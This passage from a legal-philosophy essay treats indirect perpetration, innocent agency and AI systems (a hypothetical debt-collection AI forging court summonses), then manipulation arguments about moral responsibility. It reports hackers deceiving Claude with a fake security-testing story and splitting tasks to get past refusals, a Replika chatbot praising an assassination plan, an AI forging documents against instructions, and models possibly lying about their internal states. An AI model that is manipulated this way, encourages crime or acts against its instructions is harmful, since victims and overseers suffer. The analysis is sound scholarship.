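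The more practical objection is that courts don't need the doctrine. An instigator faces the same range of penalties as a perpetrator, so a judge can punish a dictator just as severely under either label. Calling him a perpetrator does mean that prosecutors don't have to prove he induced a particular subordinate to commit a particular crime. Kretschmer replies that a problem of proof shouldn't decide what the law means.

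Defenders of the doctrine, including Roxin, answer that a dictator is the central figure in the crime and that calling him an instigator treats him as peripheral. I think this would be a fairly weak reason if the label had no other consequences.

In the border case, convicting the defendants as perpetrators rather than instigators made little difference to their sentences. Keßler kept the seven and a half years and Streletz the five and a half years they had received as instigators. Albrecht's sentence rose from four and a half years to five years and one month, but that was because the trial court had treated him as a helper, which the appeal court could also have corrected by calling him an instigator.

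The label mattered more in the Cat King case. German courts treat murder and the lesser form of intentional killing as separate offences. R's attack counted as attempted murder because he took his victim by surprise, but the prosecution couldn't prove that H and P had intended the surprise. Kretschmer explains that, as instigators, they would have been guilty only of instigating the lesser offence, whatever their own base motives. Those motives made them guilty of attempted murder because they were perpetrators. This result depends on a peculiarity of German homicide law, but English courts faced a similar problem in *R v Richards*, the case of the wife who arranged her husband's beating.

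The objection is most convincing when the organisation is an ordinary company. The BGH said its approach could also settle who is responsible for crimes in businesses. Most German writers disagree, because they accept Roxin's condition that the organisation must operate outside the law. Kretschmer points out that an employee of a lawful company can refuse a criminal instruction and that employment law protects him if he does. His manager may hope he will obey but can't count on it as the East German leaders could.

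### Katanga and Ongwen

The German legislature left open whether a person can commit a crime through someone who is also guilty. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, expressly settles the question. Article 25(3)(a), reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*, covers a person who commits a crime through another, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

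The court first explored Roxin's theory in detail in the case of Germain Katanga, a militia leader in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2008 the judges who confirmed the charges made automatic obedience the central requirement. Having replaceable subordinates was only one way to secure it. A leader could also use strict and violent training, for example by abducting children and teaching them to shoot, pillage, rape and kill.

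The trial judges agreed that automatic obedience was crucial, but in 2014 they found that Katanga's militia had no centralised and effective chain of command, so he hadn't controlled the crimes through it. They instead convicted him as an accessory for contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose.

Dominic Ongwen commanded fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army, a strictly disciplined Ugandan rebel group. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 crimes. For some of them, including killings in attacks on camps for displaced people, it held that he had acted through his soldiers. The group had abducted Ongwen himself as a child and trained him to fight, but the court still held him responsible as a perpetrator. It rejected his defences of duress and mental illness, and the appeal judges upheld his convictions in 2022.

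### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI model seem at first to be ideal examples of Roxin's replaceable subordinates. An operator can stop one copy and start another within seconds, and it makes no difference to the operator which copy does the work. In one respect, copies fit the theory better than the border guards did. When a refugee was climbing the Berlin Wall, only the guards on the spot could shoot, and if they had refused, it would have been too late to find others. Another copy of a model can often take over in time.

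Being able to replace people gives a leader control because different people respond differently to the same order. Suppose each of ten guards has an even chance of refusing, and each decides independently. The chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand, so the leader can be almost certain someone will carry out the order. Now suppose there is an even chance that a model's training will make it refuse, and that all its copies respond alike. The chance that all ten copies refuse is still one in two, so the leader gains nothing by replacing a copy that refuses with another.

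Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Their responses vary, and a different wording may produce a different answer, so a manager whose request fails may succeed on the fifth attempt. He may also switch to another company's model, in which case he does overcome refusals by replacement. His persistence is good evidence that he wanted the forgery, but someone who has to keep trying until a system complies doesn't have the near-automatic obedience that the theory requires.

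Training seems a better comparison than copying. A developer that trained a model to carry out any order, however criminal, would have secured obedience in something like the way the judges described in Katanga's case, though without the violence. A model trained to refuse criminal requests is closer to the employee of a lawful company. In both cases the developer has shaped the system's readiness to obey. The manager can exploit that readiness if he knows about it, as the German test requires, but he doesn't control the training. The developer does, but may not intend, or even know about, any particular crime. Control and intention may therefore belong to different people, whereas the East German leaders had both.

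The comparison has another difficulty. Roxin needed replaceability to explain how a leader could control people who were free to refuse. If an AI system has no such freedom, it is simpler to treat it as a tool, without a theory about replaceable subordinates. The theory becomes useful only if AI systems can make choices for which they are responsible.

### Whether a machine can be "another person"

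Five of the seven victims in the border case died because of mines rather than a guard's gunfire. The BGH treated the soldiers who installed the mines as the people who acted, and the leaders as acting through those soldiers, so it did not need to ask whether the leaders had acted through a mine.

An AI system can do far more than a mine, but *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) reaches a similar result. Coco argues that a human who commits a crime through an AI system is a direct perpetrator, because the system is an instrument and not, at least for now, a person. Some scholars would instead treat the system as an innocent agent under article 25(3)(a). The words "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" might seem to allow this, since a machine isn't criminally responsible, but in Coco's view the system doesn't count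 as an "other person".

This reading is more natural because the clause still requires another person, even though that person need not be responsible. Coco adds that the choice matters little, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

One of Coco's examples is a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's forces, unaware of this, use the system and it strikes civilians. Coco compares the specialist to someone pulling a trigger. But enemy soldiers put the system into operation, so a court could say that the specialist acted through those soldiers, as unwitting agents, without deciding what the machine was.

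The distinction between a person and an instrument matters much more for accessories. Coco notes that aiding a crime requires somebody to commit one. If a fully autonomous system did everything and the law doesn't recognise it as capable of crime, there is no crime to aid. Instigation, Kretschmer's alternative to organisational control, has the same limit, so it isn't available when the manager has instructed only a machine. The manager is then either a perpetrator or, for an offence that requires intention, not guilty.

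Whether the developer could be an accessory then depends on whether the manager commits a crime. In version A, the manager commits a crime through the system, and a developer who knowingly helped him could be an accessory. In version C, the manager commits no such crime as long as he doesn't know about the forgery, so the developer couldn't be an accessory to one.

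## Treating an AI system as an innocent agent

A court that won't count an AI system as "another person" can still convict the manager who orders a forgery, because he commits the crime using the system as his instrument. Many writers on AI and criminal law call the system an innocent agent anyway. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) popularized the idea and set out three models for deciding who, or what, is guilty when an AI system does something the law forbids.

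### Hallevy's three models

*Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) describes Hallevy's model of "perpetration via another", which requires a human with the mens rea for the offence and a machine that carries out the forbidden act. Hallevy credits the system with no mental capacity and compares it to a screwdriver, whose "action" is really the action of whoever holds it. His examples are a robot programmed to burn down a factory at night and a guard robot that attacks intruders on its owner's orders. The guilty person may be the programmer or the user, depending on which of them set the system up to commit the crime.

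This model fits version A of the debt-collection case, where the manager orders the forged summonses, and version B, where he tells the system that they are genuine. Hallevy doesn't apply it to a system that commits an offence because of its own accumulated experience, or to software that nobody designed or directed to commit that offence, so it doesn't cover versions C and D.

His natural-probable-consequence model comes from the law on accomplices. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, illustrate the doctrine with a gang that plans a bank robbery without meaning to kill anyone. One robber shoots a guard, and the others are guilty of the killing too if a reasonable person would have foreseen it. (English law no longer goes this far. In *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing a companion's further crime is only evidence of an intention to help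 with it.)

Commentators disagree about what the AI version of this model requires. Kızılırmak says the human must have planned some crime, and the system must then commit a further or worse one. That would cover a manager who orders forged summonses and finds that the system has also forged arrest warrants. Bar News and *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a literature review by King and colleagues, describe the model as also covering programmers and users who planned no crime but were negligent or reckless.

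Neither reading helps much to hold the manager liable in version C, where he only sets a collection target. Kızılırmak's reading excludes him because he planned nothing unlawful. The wider reading may include him, but forgery and the section 135 offence of delivering a false summons both require more than negligence or recklessness.

The direct liability model doesn't need a guilty human, but a prosecutor would have to prove both the act and the mens rea against the system itself. It is the only model that could produce a forgery conviction in version D, where the system forges summonses against everyone's instructions, and it could also produce one in version C. Hallevy thinks machines can meet the mental requirement because "the process of analysis in AI systems parallels that of human understanding" (quoted by King and colleagues). Hallevy's later *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability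 of AI Systems and Outer Circles* presents all three models as working within the current definitions of criminal law.

### Whether a system could have a guilty mind

Criminal intention involves awareness as well as will. Lagioia and Sartor borrow a definition of awareness that requires perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and predicting what will happen next, and they argue that some machines do all three. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, took in the position on the board, worked out its possible moves and predicted its opponent's replies.

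They base their account of the will on a design called belief-desire-intention, which draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. Such a system stores beliefs, goals and a library of plans, and it intends something when it has selected a plan to carry out. Suppose its user asks for the cheapest copy of a song that it can find in fifteen minutes. It searches, then forms the belief that a certain seller has the best price and the intention to buy from that seller.

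Many of today's AI agents run on language models, which have no separate store of beliefs for an expert witness to examine. But Lagioia and Sartor also offer a looser test for belief. An internal state counts as a belief in a fact if the system adopts that state because of the fact, and the state then helps make the system behave as the fact requires.

In version D, this means asking whether anything inside the system distinguished real summonses from forged ones. An investigator could rerun the system on accounts where the court had issued a summons. If it logged the real ones correctly and mislabelled only the forged ones, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had registered the falsity. If it logged everything as a reminder, the label would be very little evidence either way. The system's own explanation would be weaker evidence because, as Lagioia and Sartor point out, a system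 might lie about its internal states when the truth would interfere with its objectives.

Hallevy's claim is defensible if mental states are defined by their function. On that view, a machine could know, in the sense that section 135 requires, that a summons is false. King and colleagues report the opposing view, that a machine only connects symbols to other symbols and so does not understand what they mean. Criminal courts rarely face this dispute, because they assume that a human defendant has a mind and ask only what was in it.

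Even a system that passed the test wouldn't be guilty of a crime today, because the criminal law would first have to make it a legal person, at least in the limited sense of giving it duties that carry penalties. Lagioia and Sartor don't argue for this under present conditions. King and colleagues add that a machine can't contest a guilty verdict, and that blaming the machine alone could weaken deterrence for the people behind it.

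A system's mental state could matter even if nobody prosecutes it. Lagioia and Sartor imagine a medical robot that follows the usual protocol and kills a patient with a drug because it doesn't know the patient is allergic. Its makers should give it better information or restrict what it does. If the robot knows about the allergy and gives the drug to save money on treatment, its makers have to stop it from adopting that kind of plan, because better information won't help.

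In English law, an agent can be innocent even if he knows what he is doing. A nine-year-old who knows that stealing is wrong is still an innocent agent, because he is too young to be guilty of theft. An AI system that knows a summons is false should count as innocent for the same reason, as long as the law treats it as incapable of crime. Otherwise the manager in version A could improve his legal position by buying a cleverer system. Hallevy suggests that a system with such knowledge is no longer an innocent agent, because he withdraws the first model when the system is only "semi-innocent". Lagioia and Sartor also say that if a human took the place of such a system, the case would be one of complicity.

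### What "agent" adds to "tool"

Kızılırmak, who writes mainly about German law, thinks applying the doctrine to AI is unnecessary and misguided. Someone who commits a crime through another person controls that person's will, and Kızılırmak thinks current AI systems have no will to control. On this view, they also can't perform an act in the sense criminal law requires, and they can't be the "another" in the German code, who has to be human. Coco reached a similar conclusion about the Rome Statute.

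Kızılırmak thinks prosecutors don't need the innocent agent doctrine, because ordinary causation already links the human to the harm. If programmers deliberately leave pavements out of a self-driving car's training data so that it will hit pedestrians, they are guilty in the same way as someone who uses a gun. Even Hallevy, in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, says robots used as mere tools were not really different from screwdrivers, cars or telephones. If that is right, it is hard to see why we should call such a robot an agent when we don't call a screwdriver one.

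Kızılırmak also points out that supporters of the doctrine disagree about which systems it suits. Some would apply it only to simple systems that depend entirely on their users. Others say it requires far more advanced systems, because nobody can trick or dominate something without a mind. The first group seems to be thinking of a complicated tool, and the second of something like a child.

Unlike a gun, an AI system interprets its orders. When the manager in version A tells the system to send a debtor a fake summons, the system chooses the wording, the layout and perhaps the invented case number. These choices make no difference under section 135, which also covers causing someone to receive the summons.

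Forgery is harder because it requires *making* the false document. A manager who types a fake summons on a word processor has plainly made it. It is a bit less natural to say that he made it if he gave an AI system a one-line order and never looked at the result. Calling the system an innocent agent would solve the problem by treating its work as his. Calling it a tool would also lead to a conviction, but would slightly stretch the meaning of "make". That seems tolerable, since someone who starts an automatic press has surely made the banknotes it prints.

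Where a statute defines the rule, its exact wording could matter more than the theory. The Model Penal Code refers to a "person", which seems to exclude machines, but the federal rule on willfully causing an act does not obviously require a person to have performed the act. A federal prosecutor could therefore argue that the rule covers the manager, whether the system is a tool or an agent.

### A system that someone has lied to

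The manager in version B lies to the system because he thinks it might refuse if it had the truth, a reason he would not have to lie to a gun. The lie makes version B the closest match to the traditional cases, especially *R v Butt*, where an employee gave false information to an honest bookkeeper, who entered it. The system does the forbidden act, but only the manager knows the fact that makes it forbidden, and he uses the system's ignorance to get the act done.

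Kızılırmak accepts that people can manipulate AI systems but says that this isn't the same as controlling their will. The objection has some force in German law, where the theory depends on control, but less in English law, since the mother in *R v Michael* had no control over the boy who gave her baby the poison. Version B also doesn't require the system to have a will, only to behave differently according to what its user tells it.

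Something very like version B has already happened. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in November 2025, describes how hackers used its model Claude to attack roughly thirty organisations and break into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

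The hackers' story about defensive tests misled the model about the purpose of its work. The Benjamin Field case suggests that ignorance of another person's purpose isn't enough to make someone innocent, but the story also hid the lack of permission. A security company can lawfully break into a client's network because the client has agreed to it, and without that agreement the break-in is a crime. A human tester who believed the story would have been innocent, and the hackers would have been guilty of the break-in he carried out.

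It can be hard to tell whether a system believed a false story. A model may write that the story looks doubtful and then carry on, as a dishonest clerk might pretend to believe a convenient excuse. This shouldn't affect the manager's guilt, because he has the required knowledge either way. If the law can't convict the system, it counts as an innocent agent whether or not it believed the story.

A lie told to get around a system's refusal is also good evidence of the liar's intent. King and colleagues describe a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that designers should make systems refuse criminal orders unless the deployer explicitly overrides the refusal. The override would then help to prove the deployer's intent, much as the lie does.

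### An act with no guilty mind behind it

Innocent agency doesn't work in version C. The doctrine attributes an act to someone who already has a guilty mind, but it can't supply the guilty mind. Even if a court treated the system's forgery as the manager's own act, the manager would still not have known about it. *'Hard AI Crime'*, by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor, uses the term in its title for an AI system's intentional crime for which no human is criminally responsible.

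Lagioia and Sartor explore the problem through a real case. In 2014 artists ran the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot with a weekly budget of $100 in Bitcoin that bought random items from an online black market. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade keys and ten ecstasy pills, which the artists put on display in Switzerland. The public prosecutor in St Gallen seized the bot and the drugs. The prosecutor dropped the charges three months later, because the public interest in the questions raised by the artwork justified exhibiting the pills.

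Lagioia and Sartor change the facts and get different results. If the artists had designed the bot to buy drugs and it had no mens rea of its own, it would be their innocent agent. If they had meant it to buy drugs and it had also bought weapons, the natural-probable-consequence doctrine might make them guilty of both purchases. If they had neither intended the drug purchase nor taken an unreasonable risk of it, no human would be guilty. This last scenario is closest to version C.

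The real artists were probably in between. They sent a bot to a market where it was likely to find illegal goods and set no suitable limits on what it could buy. Lagioia and Sartor think this could make them guilty if recklessness or negligence were enough for the offence. The bot chose its purchases at random, so it is a poor example of a criminal planner. A system that works out that forged summonses will bring in money is much more capable, but its user may find it no easier to predict.

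Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American lawyers, compares two older cases that bear on how much warning would make the manager in version C reckless. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour, after repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court later held that she could be guilty of that charge only if she had been aware that she was endangering someone's life. In the other case, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

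A manager who has received no complaints and has no reason to suspect forgery is in a stronger position than either defendant. A manager who knows the system has sent fake legal papers before and gives it the same target again looks more like Knoller. Even then, recklessness wouldn't be enough to convict him of forgery.

### Using the system as evidence about people

If a conviction depends on what people knew and wanted, better evidence of that would help. In *Operational Agency*, Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang suggest that courts study how an AI system works to learn about the people who designed, deployed and used it. They don't propose making the system a legal person.

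They look first at the system's goals as evidence of intention. Developers write the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training, and choose the data for later fine-tuning. If developers explicitly design the reward function to get round copyright protection, that is direct evidence that they wanted the system to do so. A broad goal such as maximising user engagement at all costs would point more towards recklessness or negligence.

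The system's ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight. If the collection system flagged the fake summons in its logs as probably illegal, a firm that had those logs would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang would go further and treat a developer as knowing the risks that its training data reflects.

They treat safety design as evidence of whether people took enough care. They use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless if B < PL. B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose having someone check a new letter template would cost the collection firm £200, and a batch of forged summonses would cost debtors £100,000. The firm should pay for the check if the chance of forgery without it is more than 0.2 per cent.

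An accident shows why it can be useful to study a system's design. In October 2023 a Cruise self-driving car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Its sensors had detected her, but the software misclassified the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant to be safe. With no human driver to blame, the obvious place to look for fault was in how the company had designed and tested that response.

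This approach seems more useful for negligence than for crimes that require knowledge. A warning in an unread log shows what the firm could have known, but section 135 requires actual knowledge. The log might help the debtors win compensation, but it wouldn't by itself make the manager guilty of forgery.

A system's goals are also not always good evidence of what its makers wanted. Mukherjee and Chang describe those goals as the "encoded, operational will of its human creators". That is plausible for a reward function somebody wrote deliberately, but training can also produce behaviour nobody wanted. In version D, the developer trained the system not to forge documents, and that training is much better evidence of the developer's intentions than the forgery is. Courts would also need a reliable way to tell what goals a system has, which is hard.

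Treating developers as if they knew everything in their training data has a similar weakness. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has probably processed descriptions of almost every common fraud. If that were enough to make a fraud foreseeable, almost every fraud committed with the model would qualify, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that courts would still have to work out the limits of this idea.

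### When the system hires people

In one of Mukherjee and Chang's examples, a system delegates work to other systems. A user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches several "ScraperBots", which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Krook is interested in systems that delegate work to humans.

An AI agent with a payment card and an account on a freelance platform can hire people, whom Krook calls taskers, to do physical jobs. In February 2026 an AI agent used RentAHuman, a website for this purpose, to advertise for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. The site is opaque and some users have called it a scam, but Krook thinks it proves that such arrangements are possible.

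Taskers may not realise that they are helping with a crime. The usual roles are then reversed, with a machine giving the instructions and a human as the innocent agent. Suppose the debt-collection system pays a courier to hand out sealed envelopes containing the forged summonses. The courier doesn't know that he is delivering false court papers, so he isn't guilty under section 135. If he opens an envelope, realises that the summons is fake and delivers the rest anyway, he is guilty as a perpetrator.

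Krook sets out three scenarios, and the tasker's innocence has a different effect in each. In one, a lawful objective leads to a crime, as in version C but with an extra person involved. If neither the user nor the tasker knows about the crime and courts can't legally convict the AI agent, there is still nobody to convict, so Krook proposes changing the law.

In another scenario, the user is anonymous. He may well be guilty, but prosecutors can't find him or prove what he intended. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, include both kinds of failure when they say that criminal law falls short where there are no "practically or legally identifiable" criminals further up the chain. The two failures seem to need different remedies, because better record-keeping might identify an anonymous user, but the manager in version C would still lack a guilty mind.

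In Krook's remaining scenario, a user tells a team of AI agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire taskers to help. The doctrine of innocent agency works well here because the user has the guilty mind and unwitting humans carry out the forbidden act. The hiring removes one of the objections to using the doctrine for AI, since the taskers are undoubtedly people. The user hasn't chosen them and may not know they exist, but the mother in *Michael* hadn't chosen the boy either.

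AI systems can also encourage people who are guilty themselves. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested with a crossbow in 2021 after planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. When he told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, it called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could carry it out. Krook thinks a human who had said this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because English law requires very little encouragement. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal accepted that a husband could be guilty of murdering his wife merely for saying "oh goody" when another man told him he was going to kill her. Chail had a mental illness, but he was still guilty, so he wasn't an innocent agent. The chatbot's encouragement could make someone else an accessory only if that person had intended it to encourage a crime.

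## Manipulation arguments about moral responsibility

The law rarely excuses people because of where their values came from. Dominic Ongwen, for example, was convicted even though he had been abducted as a child. One can agree with that verdict and still feel that his childhood should matter. Philosophers have tried to isolate this feeling by inventing cases in which someone else supplies a person's values, and the person then acts on them knowingly and willingly.

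Philosophers mostly use manipulation cases to argue about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one possible future. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century ago already fixed what you would do today. Incompatibilists hold that nobody can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, and compatibilists hold that people can. Neither side has to say whether our world is deterministic. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, think we do sometimes act freely and responsibly. Others, such as the American philosopher Derk Pereboom, doubt that we are responsible even if determinism is false.

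Pereboom is concerned with the kind of responsibility that involves what he calls basic desert, the idea that someone who understood that she was doing wrong deserves blame for that reason alone, even if blaming her would do no good. He thinks we could give up this idea and keep most of what we should want from our moral practices, including much of the criminal law.

Compatibilists have to explain why a person whose actions are determined is responsible for some of them and not others. Harry Frankfurt argued that people are responsible when they act on desires they want to act on and wholeheartedly stand behind. Other compatibilists require reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act differently because of them. A thief who would have walked away if he had seen a policeman has some of this capacity, while a man whose compulsion would make him steal in front of the policeman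 does not. A person whose actions are determined can meet both conditions, because they concern how he thinks and what he would have done in other circumstances.

The manipulation argument tries to show that no such conditions are enough. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give its usual form, which is roughly this:

1. A certain manipulated agent is not responsible for what she does, even though she meets the compatibilist's conditions.
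2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do.

The argument needs a case in which the manipulation is disturbing enough to make the first premise convincing but leaves the agent normal enough to make the second convincing, and such a case is hard to construct.

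### Beth, Plum and Ernie

Alfred Mele introduced a thought experiment about two philosophers, Ann and Beth, in 1995. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought has decided she wants more in her life than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out which values drive Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Neither woman knows. Beth now works as hard as Ann does, and when she reflects on her new life she fully approves of it. Yet her work seems to be her own in a weaker sense than Ann's is.

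Mele later wrote a more violent version. Chuck had doubts about torturing animals when he was young, so he trained himself to enjoy cruelty without reservation, and he has now killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon. Most people will blame Chuck, but many won't blame Sally.

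Sally's case supports the first premise well but gives little support to the second, because people's characters are almost never replaced overnight. Pereboom tries to close the gap between such cases and ordinary life gradually, using four cases. In each, Professor Plum decides to kill a man called White for personal gain, and does so.

In case 1, neuroscientists can affect Plum's brain with radio-like technology. Just before he starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that this will lead him to decide to murder White. He wouldn't have killed White otherwise. But Plum is often selfish, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different in certain ways.

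In case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum only at the start of his life, making him reason selfishly much of the time. In case 3, he gets the same tendencies from how his community raises him. In case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in case 1 and that no relevant difference separates any case from the next, so he isn't responsible in any of them. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did in all four cases.

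Mele's zygote case, which Kearns (2011) quotes in full in *Aborting the zygote argument*, has no intermediate steps. Diana is a goddess who knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. Diana has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will decide after rational deliberation to do what brings the event about. Thirty years later he does it. Ernie is sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled, and nobody has interfered with him since his conception. Mele adds that Diana also planned the rest of Ernie's life, to block the reply that he is at least responsible for that.

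Ernie's case is the reverse of Sally's. It is easy to believe that he resembles an ordinary person in a deterministic universe, because a twin universe could contain a man who grew from an identical zygote, produced by chance, and lives an identical life. It is less obvious that Ernie is blameless. Mele is undecided about that, although he sees no way to reject the second premise, which is that Ernie resembles the ordinary person.

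### Holding the manipulated agent responsible

A compatibilist who rejects the first premise and holds the manipulated agent responsible gives what Michael McKenna calls a hard-line reply. Frankfurt thought that even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he observes that circumstances we don't control have made all of us what we are. He thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances were natural forces or other people's designs.

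This view is simple and consistent, but it commits Frankfurt to blaming Sally for George's death just as he would blame Chuck. In 1987 Gary Watson, who also looks to the agent's present state of mind, showed how hard such blame can be even in a real case. He described Robert Alton Harris's callous murder of two boys, and then Harris's life of abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson didn't argue that this past had left Harris unable to act responsibly, and it may have made him a responsible and thoroughly vicious man. Yet readers who learn about it tend to become ambivalent about blaming him, and a hard-liner has to explain why.

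One explanation is that the manipulated agent is responsible for fewer things. McKenna suggested in 2004 that someone like Sally is as responsible for her crime as an unmanipulated killer would be, but is not responsible for the character that led to it. Chuck, by contrast, is guilty both of a killing and of turning himself into a killer. Other philosophers argue that the manipulated agent deserves less blame for the act itself. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum deserves less blame in case 1 because the neuroscientists have made it harder for him than for most people to do the right thing.

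Patrick Todd thinks that even this concession is enough to refute compatibilism. If Ernie deserves less blame because of how he came to exist, and he is no different from an ordinary person whose actions are determined, then determinism makes everyone less blameworthy. But as Capes and Tierney have both argued, a compatibilist could accept that determinism makes people somewhat less blameworthy, as long as some blame remains.

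McKenna's best-known reply reverses Pereboom's argument. Pereboom argues from Plum's innocence in case 1, where neuroscientists manipulate him, to his innocence in case 4, where he is an ordinary man. McKenna starts with case 4 instead. A fair-minded person who is undecided about determinism has no decisive reason to say that this Plum isn't responsible, so she should suspend judgement. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should suspend judgement about case 1 as well. McKenna adds that people sometimes change radically without planning or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts do, and we don't normally treat them as blameless afterwards.

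Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, does something similar for Ernie. John and Mary conceive a child by accident, despite using contraception properly. Thirty years later their son, also called Ernie, performs some action in a normal, reasonable frame of mind. Fischer is inclined to say that he is responsible for it. Fischer then changes the parents' attitudes one at a time. In one version they wanted a baby, in another they wanted a particular sort of baby, and in another they had sex at that exact moment believing that it would make their son act in that way thirty years later. None of these changes seems to affect the son's responsibility, even though by the last one John and Mary have much the same intentions as Diana.

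Pereboom replies that we shouldn't give special weight to intuitions about ordinary cases, because the argument calls those intuitions into question. We usually don't see the causes of our actions in everyday life, and the example of the neuroscientists makes them visible. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he also accepts that the argument can't force anyone to agree, and that a compatibilist who still finds Plum responsible isn't irrational. Fischer calls the result a dialectical stalemate. That is probably a fair description of Ernie's case, and a stalemate suits compatibilists who already have independent reasons for their view, but it gives little help to someone who hasn't chosen a side.

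The reversal doesn't help with Sally, though. It depends on the second premise, which lets us apply our verdict about the ordinary person to the manipulated one, and Sally obviously differs from ordinary people. A hard-liner who wants to blame her has to argue directly that she is blameworthy.

### Whether history matters

Someone who gives a soft-line reply agrees that the manipulated agent is not responsible but rejects the second premise, usually on the grounds that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have her values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with sunburn. Two patches of skin might look and feel identical, but a patch is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, Sally and Chuck might have identical states of mind while only Chuck is responsible.

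Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, gives a condition under which manipulation excuses someone for an action. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of action, and he was responsible for having those values. Then, very recently, manipulators changed them suddenly and radically, without his consent and through no fault of his own. As a result, he either can't bring himself to do anything else, or can do so only because of implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

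If Sally had worked to become a kind person, she would fit this description very well. Plum doesn't fit it even in case 1, because he was often selfish beforehand and isn't described as having been incapable of wanting to kill. Ernie doesn't fit it either, because he had no earlier values for Diana to erase. Mele offers the condition as one way of losing responsibility, but not the only one, so it doesn't settle whether Plum and Ernie are responsible.

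Sally can be excused without appealing to her history. Some philosophers think that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, which Sally may have lost overnight. Mele tests this idea by reversing the story, so that the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values and he spends the next day on charitable work. He now has the required ability, so on this view he deserves praise. Some defenders of the view accept that, but many people would say he deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame. If they are right, responsibility depends partly on a person's history.

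Mele requires only that a morally responsible person *not* have a certain kind of past. Fischer (2021) defends a stronger view in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility*, on which a responsible person must have the right kind of past. Mele resists this view because of imaginary beings he calls minutelings. Scientists grow a human body that has never been conscious, give it the complete psychology of a normal adult, and wake it for the single minute that it can live. Mele isn't sure whether a minuteling that had to make a moral decision at once could be responsible for it. Fischer's requirement would rule this out, since the minuteling has never acted before.

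Fischer's requirement comes from a theory he developed with Mark Ravizza. They say a person is responsible only if her action results from a way of making decisions that responds to reasons and is her own. She makes it her own, usually while growing up, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that other people can fairly praise or resent her for them. She must also base these beliefs on the evidence in an appropriate way.

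This explains why Fischer is inclined to excuse Plum in case 1 but not in case 2. In case 1, Plum is an adult who already has his own way of reasoning, and the neuroscientists override it with something he has never accepted as his own. In case 2, they give him dispositions at the beginning and then leave him alone. He grows up with these dispositions, learns what his choices do to other people, and comes to accept responsibility for how he decides. In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, Fischer compares this to playing the cards one is dealt. Nobody chooses their initial temperament, and Fischer doesn't think it matters whether genes or neuroscientists supplied it. Ernie is also responsible on this view, because Diana finished her work before he had any way of reasoning for her to override.

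Fischer holds this view tentatively. He suggests that Plum might be responsible in case 1, though much less to blame, if the egoistic urge was strong but resistible. He admits that his theory of ownership needs more work.

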